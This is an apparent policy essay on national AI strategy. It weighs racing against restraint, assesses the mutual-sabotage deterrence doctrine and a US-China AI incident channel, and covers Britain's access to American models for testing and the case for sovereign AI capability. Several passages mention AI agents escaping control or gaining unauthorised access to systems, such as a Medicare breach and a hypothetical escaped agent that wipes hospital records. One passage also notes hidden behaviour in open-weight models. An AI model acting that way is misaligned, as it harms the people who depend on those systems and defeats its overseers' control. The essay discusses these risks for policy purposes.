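Each strategy has the lowest expected loss in at least one row. Restraint beats staying ahead if the rival is at least 38% likely to join when the chance of catastrophe is 20%, or at least 86% likely when it is 2%. These thresholds also depend on how the rival is expected to behave as leader. If the loss from its lead were 2 instead of 10, they would fall to 11% and 56%. The national project is the most fragile choice, because its expected loss is higher than that of staying ahead in every row if the chance of a seizure of power is above 5%.

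A government can also change some of these figures. In the high-risk case, raising the rival's chance of joining from 20% to 80% cuts the loss under the best strategy from 17 to 9.2. Research into verification is therefore valuable even to a government that currently intends to race, if it thinks the danger might be large.

### Deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let another build AI that could dominate it. Spies would discover the project, and the threatened state could then damage the training run with a covert cyberattack. If that failed, it could attack the data centre or its power supply. Because every government would expect this, none would make an open bid for dominance. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.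 It also recommends keeping AI chips and model weights away from terrorists, and opposes a Manhattan Project for AI because rivals would notice it and respond.

One important weakness of the nuclear comparison is that a nuclear state retaliates after an attack that nobody could miss, whereas a state sabotaging a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds, on evidence about software inside a guarded building. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project. It would have a 74% chance of discovering a project that takes six months, but only a 36% chance of discovering one that takes two. Faster AI research would therefore weaken deterrence when states needed it most.

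*Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) also doubts that sabotage would stop a project for long. A developer with backups can restart, so the attacker would have to strike repeatedly. RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) questions whether threats of preventive attack would produce stability. A government that expects an attack on its data centres may hide them or threaten to retaliate, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons.

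The doctrine identifies a real danger but is less convincing as a description of a stable arrangement. States will probably consider sabotage if they believe a rival is about to gain decisive power, so they have good reason to agree in advance on what each side would regard as a threat. The doctrine also deals only with a state that uses AI to dominate others, not with a system that escapes everyone's control. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the paper and is now Meta's chief AI officer, warned about that second danger in November 2026, when, according to VOA, he said it was "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control of a vastly more capable superintelligence.

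### The American and Chinese dialogue

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a separate channel for serious incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what the two sides would tell each other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). On 10 November Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

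Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" without giving details. In 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower commitment, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published it.

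The wording matters because a human can be involved without deciding much. An officer who approves 200 targets in ten minutes has three seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A useful agreement would name the decisions that a person must make, such as whether to attack an early-warning satellite, and require that the person have enough time and information to make them.

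The incident channel is more promising because both countries need it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests using it whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have counted under Triolo's rule but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold gives officials practice and reveals patterns, but it also requires each government to admit more.

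Triolo points out that the US and Chinese governments first need domestic rules that require AI companies to report serious incidents to them. The White House can't warn Beijing about an escaped AI agent if the developer hasn't reported it. China already requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, but the American reporting duty for AI developers is still mostly a demand not backed by law.

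Even a prompt warning is of little use if it isn't credible. Suppose American hospitals lose their records in an attack from Chinese servers, and US officials think it 70% likely that the attack was deliberate. China's government then calls to say that an AI agent has escaped. If China would make that call after 80% of real accidents but only 20% of deliberate attacks, the officials should lower their estimate to about 37%. If it would call equally often in both cases, their estimate should stay at 70%. China therefore needs to give the Americans something they can check, such as the agent's logs or instructions for stopping it.

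McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can currently achieve. That may be true of treaties, but a channel with trained staff and an agreed form for reporting incidents would require much less trust than a treaty. It would be useful under any of the three strategies, because a country that is racing has just as much reason as any other to avoid a war over an accident. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least name the officials who would take calls on this channel.

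### Britain and the American request

The most important lesson for countries without frontier developers is that even a government with good access to foreign models can be denied one. Through its AI Security Institute, Britain had better access to American models than any other foreign government, but in September the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee and stressed that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

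The White House's request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from AISI became public later that month. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to test the models and secure the country's own systems first, and that it already did this for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

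The news came at a bad time for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who was at the United Nations proposing common global standards and a leading role for AISI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

The companies had little incentive to resist the White House, since doing so could have brought another order like the one that took Fable 5 off the market. AISI's tests were voluntary, so refusing them broke no British law. Anthropic did say it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

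On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models. The Tribune reports that he credited weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, including a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. But the only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the White House's reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express notes that the announcement didn't list all the models. The announcement therefore doesn't establish that AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or that the White House had withdrawn its request.

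The American reason has some merit, because a government that learns a model has a dangerous cyber skill will want to repair its own networks before more people have the model. But British hospitals also need time to repair theirs. If American officials take 30 days and the company releases the model the next day, British testers will get it no earlier than criminals do.

AISI depends on two permissions, one from the developer and one from the developer's government, and either can end without notice. If both ended, Britain would keep its staff, test ranges and past results, and could still test open-weight models to get a delayed picture of what AI can do. But it would know much less about how a particular closed model behaves and how well its safeguards work, because those findings don't carry over from one product to another.

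Britain could ask the United States for a written agreement that requires, say, 60 days' notice before either government restricts the other's testing. The US government could still break it, but it would have to do so openly, and British ministers would have time to prepare.

### What other countries can bargain with

| Source of leverage | Who has most of it | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
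|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | European Union | Information and safety measures for products sold there | Hardly reaches models that stay inside a company |
| Chips and equipment | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | A voice in who can build data centres | Works slowly and invites retaliation |
| Testing skill | Britain | Early access and influence over standards | Ends when a developer or its government refuses |
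| Coalitions | Groups of medium-sized economies | A bigger market and shared costs | Slow decisions, and members can drop out |
| Domestic models | France, Canada, South Korea | A fallback if foreign suppliers withdraw | Usually weaker, and often built on foreign chips |
| Resilience | Any country that pays for it | Less damage, whatever others decide | Doesn't influence the frontier |

Market access gives the European Union leverage over developers because few companies want to give up about 450 million potential customers. A small country has less leverage. Suppose a developer earns $300 million a year there, and a national testing rule would cost it $500 million in staff and delays. The developer would do better to leave. If five such countries accepted one shared set of tests at the same total cost, the developer would risk losing $1.5 billion a year by leaving and would probably comply.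 The government of the country that hosts the developer can still retaliate, for example with tariffs, and these may hurt the small countries more than the rule hurts the developer.

Suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment are harder to replace than customers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips. But chips already in a data centre keep working after an embargo, so threatening one would do little in a crisis that lasts weeks. ASML's most advanced machines also need a light source made in San Diego, which the US could withhold. Dutch and Taiwanese leverage is more useful in slow negotiations, where either government could insist on location checks in new chips or a share of the computing power.

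Testing skill is valuable as long as the developer learns something from it, but it won't persuade a host government to share a model it considers too sensitive. Britain will also hold the G20 presidency in 2027, so it can put testing on the agenda, but it can't compel Washington to agree.

Some countries have offered land, money and electricity. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United Arab Emirates obtained American computing power by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China. The UAE will also host OpenAI's first foreign site in the Stargate data-centre programme. But in November, KJZZ reports, Trump said the United States would not let its companies build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that tried. If he carries this out, cheap electricity will be worth much less in negotiations.

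### Securing access or building at home

The Tony Blair Institute paper by Song and colleagues is the best-known case against trying to own every model and data centre. It defines sovereignty as the ability to make real choices rather than as independence. The United States and China have more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and only 32 countries have any AI-specific data centres. Most governments that tried to own everything would therefore spend vast sums on worse models than their rivals used. The paper advises them to secure access to the best foreign systems, use AI widely and combine their public demand so that suppliers take them seriously.

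Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, funds the institute and has a stake in this advice. He had given or pledged at least £257 million by 2025, according to an investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the *New Statesman*. Oracle sells cloud computing to governments and builds data centres for OpenAI, so it gains when countries rent capacity from American companies. The argument about cost is still sound. The $75 billion investment that South Korea has announced in a complete national AI industry would pay for only about two years of Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI at the full rate.

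The weaker part of Song and colleagues' paper is its assumption that a country can make its access to foreign AI predictable. The paper came out in January 2026, before the Fable 5 order and the request about AISI. It does recommend enough domestic computing power to keep healthcare and national security running if foreign access fails. After the events of 2026, that fallback deserves to be the first priority, ahead of deals for better access.

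The case for domestic capability starts from the danger of depending on foreign models. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2026) warns that this dependence creates "potential points of leverage", especially in government and defence. Chatham House adds that the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Data stored in Toronto is therefore still exposed if an American company runs the data centre.

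Canada plans to build key systems at home where possible, develop others with allies, and buy the rest. It will build a public supercomputer and create a C$500 million fund that can take shares in promising companies. It wants to keep Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models for businesses and governments, in Canada. It will also put C$50 million into its AI Safety Institute for testing, research and tracking new risks. In February 2026, Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance to share models, infrastructure and evaluation standards.

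Canada is far from independence by the strategy's own figures. The strategy estimates that commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030, while the sovereign projects under negotiation would supply 0.85 gigawatts, or about 15% of that. The advanced chips would still come from abroad. The government also wants the share of businesses that use AI to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034. If adoption grows faster than domestic capacity, Canada will be more dependent on foreign suppliers than it was before the strategy.

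The plan still makes sense, because a fallback only has to keep hospitals, tax offices and emergency services running for a few months, not match the best foreign system. A government can get much of this protection cheaply by storing a tested open-weight model and reserving domestic computers to run it. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so testers would need to look for hidden behaviour as well as measure ability. Ministries should also practise using the fallback once a year by switching off the foreign system for a day, since a fallback that staff have never used may fail when they need it.

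Canada is putting much less money into safety testing than into industry, with C$50 million for its institute and C$700 million for additional computing power for small and medium-sized firms. Domestic developers can also mislead their government or cut corners, so the government still needs to test their products.

### Resilience without permission

Resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, is the only item in the table that any country can pursue without another's consent. Keeping backups and installing security updates promptly help whether the host countries race, slow down or build a national project, so a small country doesn't have to predict which they will choose.

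Even resilience works better with good access to frontier AI. According to WAM (2026), Britain used frontier AI in two pilots that helped it find and fix more than a thousand weaknesses in government systems, and in October it said it would extend the programme. If an attacker has the newest model and the defender has only last year's, the attacker may find flaws that the defender can't. A country that expects interruptions to its access should use the best models to search its most important systems while it can, and fix the flaws they find before spending money on a national model that few people will use.
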